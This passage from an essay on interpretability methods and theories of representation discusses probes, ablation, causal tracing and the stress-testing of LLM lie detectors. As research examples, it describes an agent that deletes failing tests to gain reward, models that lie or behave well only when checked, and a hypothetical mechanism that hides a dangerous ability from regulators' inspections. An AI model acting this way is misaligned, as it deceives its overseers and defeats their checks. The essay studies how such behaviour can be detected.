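The same bias affects other methods. The units that responded most to the hard feature still carried stronger signals about the easy one, so labels based on their response profiles would be wrong. Dictionary learning is probably affected too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* points out that sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations closely, and leaving out a feature that accounts for little of the variation adds little to the reconstruction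 error.

Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same biased tools. They may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues mention the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Every step depends on information that no simple probe could find. This method is too slow for many practical uses, and training may favor simpler formats, but it shows that failing to find information in a system is weak evidence that the information is absent.

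A separate theory wouldn't remove this bias, because researchers have to find a vehicle before any theory can assign it a content.

### Functional modelling

Researchers such as Geiger and colleagues match a network to an algorithm by swapping activations. The swaps reveal causal effects, which would be the same under any theory of representation. Where people have fixed what the inputs and outputs mean, a separate theory might not change what each step represents either. But it could change what counts as a mistake, if it implied that the network is supposed to follow a different algorithm.

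A model of ideal reasoning needs even less. Ku and colleagues note that it can be useful when an LLM only roughly follows it, because the departures show what remains to be explained. Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey argue that some explanations in neuroscience could also do without representations, because one can explain and predict just as much with "causal mediators", internal states that help produce behaviour without standing for anything.

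### Beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should identify a model's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, each directed at a complete proposition. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a model in which the states for "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that wants a war. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log that records these attitudes as they occur. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

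Chalmers thinks that present methods fall far short of this. A probe relies on information, so researchers can train it only where they already know the truth, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals. Causal tracing relies on use instead. Researchers disrupt a model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restore one part at a time to see which parts bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit the part that matters most. One edited model's answers placed the tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it, but the model did not produce "The Eiffel Tower" when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". The experiment found a cause of the model's answers, but the claim that it changed a belief is much stronger.

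A thought log would need rules that map a network's internal states to their contents. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, but he expects partial theories that combine information and use. He also defends propositional attitudes against the objection that they are the wrong framework for AI. He grants that researchers may have to refine notions such as belief and desire, but argues that it would be hard to explain these systems without something like goals and models of the world. He uses "goal" broadly enough that even a thermostat has one. He suggests that a log could avoid some disputes about contact with the world by using contents that depend only on internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

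The choice of theory can change which goal researchers attribute to an agent. Suppose developers want an agent to fix bugs, but training rewards it for passing tests, and it learns to delete the tests that fail. If the internal state behind this behavior gets its content from the developers' intention, the agent has the goal of fixing bugs and pursues it badly, whereas if the content comes from what training rewarded, the agent is successfully pursuing the goal of passing tests. Shea's theory allows functions from both sources. Researchers who suppress the state and find that the agent deletes fewer tests have a useful result on either reading, but only the second gives them reason to suspect that the agent may also ignore bugs that no test covers.

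Sprevak and Fallon report that Shea also requires an agent's representations to be coherent in some sense, and the agent to have a mechanism for keeping them coherent. On this view, researchers could not attribute beliefs to an agent one probe at a time.

### How well the expected pattern holds

| Method | Typical conclusion | Assumption about representation | What would survive a separate theory |
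|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | The model fails more often when the answer is rare | None, unless researchers infer internal states from the errors | The pattern of errors |
| Ablation | This component contributes to agreement | None about content | The size of the effect |
| Response profile | This unit stands for horses | A standard that separates content from error | The list of inputs that activate the unit |
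| Probing | This layer represents refusal | Readable information is enough for content | The probe's accuracy |
| Similarity analysis | Two systems represent things alike | The largest differences in activity are the important ones | The match between distances |
| Functional modelling | The network compares two pairs | Inputs and outputs have content, and one algorithm has priority | The effects of the swaps |
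| Belief or goal attribution | The model believes that p | A theory of content, and a way to tell beliefs from other attitudes | The method's record on known cases |

The amount of theory an interpretability method needs depends more on the conclusion researchers draw than on the method. Ablation and belief attribution fit the expected pattern, in which methods that identify an internal cause need less theory. Behavioural tests are an exception because they need little theory but identify no internal cause. Causal tracing is also an exception because it identifies a cause, but researchers then report the result as a change of belief, which takes more theory to support.

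Joshi and colleagues distinguish claims about correlations, claims about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case, and warn that evidence for one kind of claim does not support the next. But more causal evidence would not by itself settle a claim about content, as the dispute over the subject and the nearest noun shows.

AI researchers may already be working with a separate concept of representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science regarding content, misrepresentation and use. If they are right, the borrowed methods have been producing results for years even though the two fields don't share a concept of representation.

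### An agreement error and a lie

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head helps an LLM make verbs agree with their subjects. She runs the model on 1,000 sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinets", and it prefers the wrong verb in 40 of them. She then replaces the head's output with its average over many other sentences, and the model gets 310 wrong. When she does the same to other heads, one at a time, there are never more than 60 errors. The altered model predicts other words almost as well as before. With these invented figures, the effect of removing the head is

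P(wrong verb | head removed) − P(wrong verb) = 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27

English grammar determines which verbs are wrong, so she needs no view about what the head represents. It might carry the number of the subject, mark the form of the coming verb, or help the model find the subject. People who favour existing, adjusted or separate theories can all accept the increase of 27 percentage points. They can also accept that it does not show that this head is the whole mechanism for subject-verb agreement, or that the effect will be as large in questions or longer sentences. More experiments could settle these doubts, but a theory of content would not help.

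Now suppose that she wants to know whether a model is lying. She trains a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applies it to the model's own answers. The model states that p, the probe classifies the statement as false, and she concludes that the model has lied. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* explains why this is a much bigger step. Lying usually means asserting something false that one does not believe, and deception requires an intention to cause a false belief. Novelists, actors and people who are simply mistaken say false things without lying. The researcher therefore needs to establish the following:

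1. The state is about whether p is true, rather than about something that usually goes with truth.
2. The state is a belief, rather than a supposition or part of a story.
3. The belief is the model's own, rather than that of a character it is playing.
4. The model is asserting that p.

Interpretability researchers can't rely on the usual ways of finding out what people believe. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of offering someone a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does. The choice reveals which event the person thinks is more likely. An LLM cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether the model would want one. But researchers can inspect and alter every activation, and they can start each test with the model's memory empty. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the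 model for a tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what eight existing probes really detect. They had three LLMs play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. The instructions alone would have revealed which answers were false. So in a second version, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the same character's instructions. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this version.

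The researchers then built three tests in which something that usually goes with truth goes with falsehood instead:

| What a probe might detect instead of truth | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the answer is | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable |
| The character's belief | The model plays a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
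| Obedience | The instructions ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]" |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A probe could still have seemed accurate before these tests. If truth and obedience go together in 95% of the training examples, a probe that detects only obedience will be right on 95% of similar examples but wrong whenever the two conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in existing lie detectors, which often fail on types of lie other than those they were built for, particularly when the conversation itself contains no clue.

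These tests address the first of the researcher's assumptions. von Klinski and colleagues deal with the third largely by definition. They call a statement a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Under this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther is lying, although an actor in the same role would not be. They defend the definition on safety grounds, because users read the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role.

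This definition treats "belief" as a pattern in the model's answers, so the result hardly depends on a theory of content. But the researchers discarded every question on which the default answer was false, so they tested the probes only where they already knew the truth. A lie detector would be most useful where nobody knows the truth, or where the assistant has a reason to mislead. If a model always concealed something when it spoke as an assistant, and the researchers did not notice its incentive to do so, they would record its false answer as its default belief.

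In such cases, what the detector's result means depends on what the state is about. Coelho Mollo worries that a network's states may track what most people would accept rather than what is true. If the state did this, the detector would report a lie when the model gave a correct but unpopular answer, and no lie when the model repeated a common mistake. Researchers can test which of the two the state tracks by using questions on which they know popular opinion is wrong. For other questions they have to extrapolate, which requires some account of why the state tracks what it does.

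### What safety claims can rest on

Behavioural tests and safety training can miss a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked. Barez and colleagues give this kind of deception as a reason to look inside models. But many useful safety claims are not about what a model's internal states represent. Developers might report that suppressing a certain direction reduced harmful answers from 12% to 2% on a set of prompts, and a separate theory of representation would not affect that result. The claim can still fail for ordinary causal reasons, for example if new prompts produce the same behaviour by another route.

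A probe can also serve as an alarm. If it detects nine in ten known lies of some kind and rarely gives false alarms, developers can use it without deciding whether its target is a belief. But that record supports using it only in similar cases.

Claims that a model is honest, or that it has no dangerous goal, depend on a theory of content. A claim that something is absent also depends on methods that would have found it if it were there. Lampinen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that current methods would, since a feature can be essential to a model's output while accounting for very little of its activity.

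Content also matters when developers decide which mechanisms to remove. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* discusses three hypothetical mechanisms that each hide information. One conceals a dangerous ability when it detects a regulator's inspection. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from somebody with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. An ablation might show that each makes the model reveal less. To decide that only the first should be removed, developers need to know what each one responds to and hides, and they need an ethical view about who is entitled to the information.

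Even describing the first mechanism involves a claim about content. The mechanism's internal state might track whether a regulator is inspecting the model, or only whether the questions have the formal wording of an inspection. If it tracks the wording, an informal inspection should uncover the ability, which developers can check. If they left content out and reported only that the model hid the ability in formal inspections and revealed it in informal ones, they would have little reason to expect any particular result from an untried kind of inspection.
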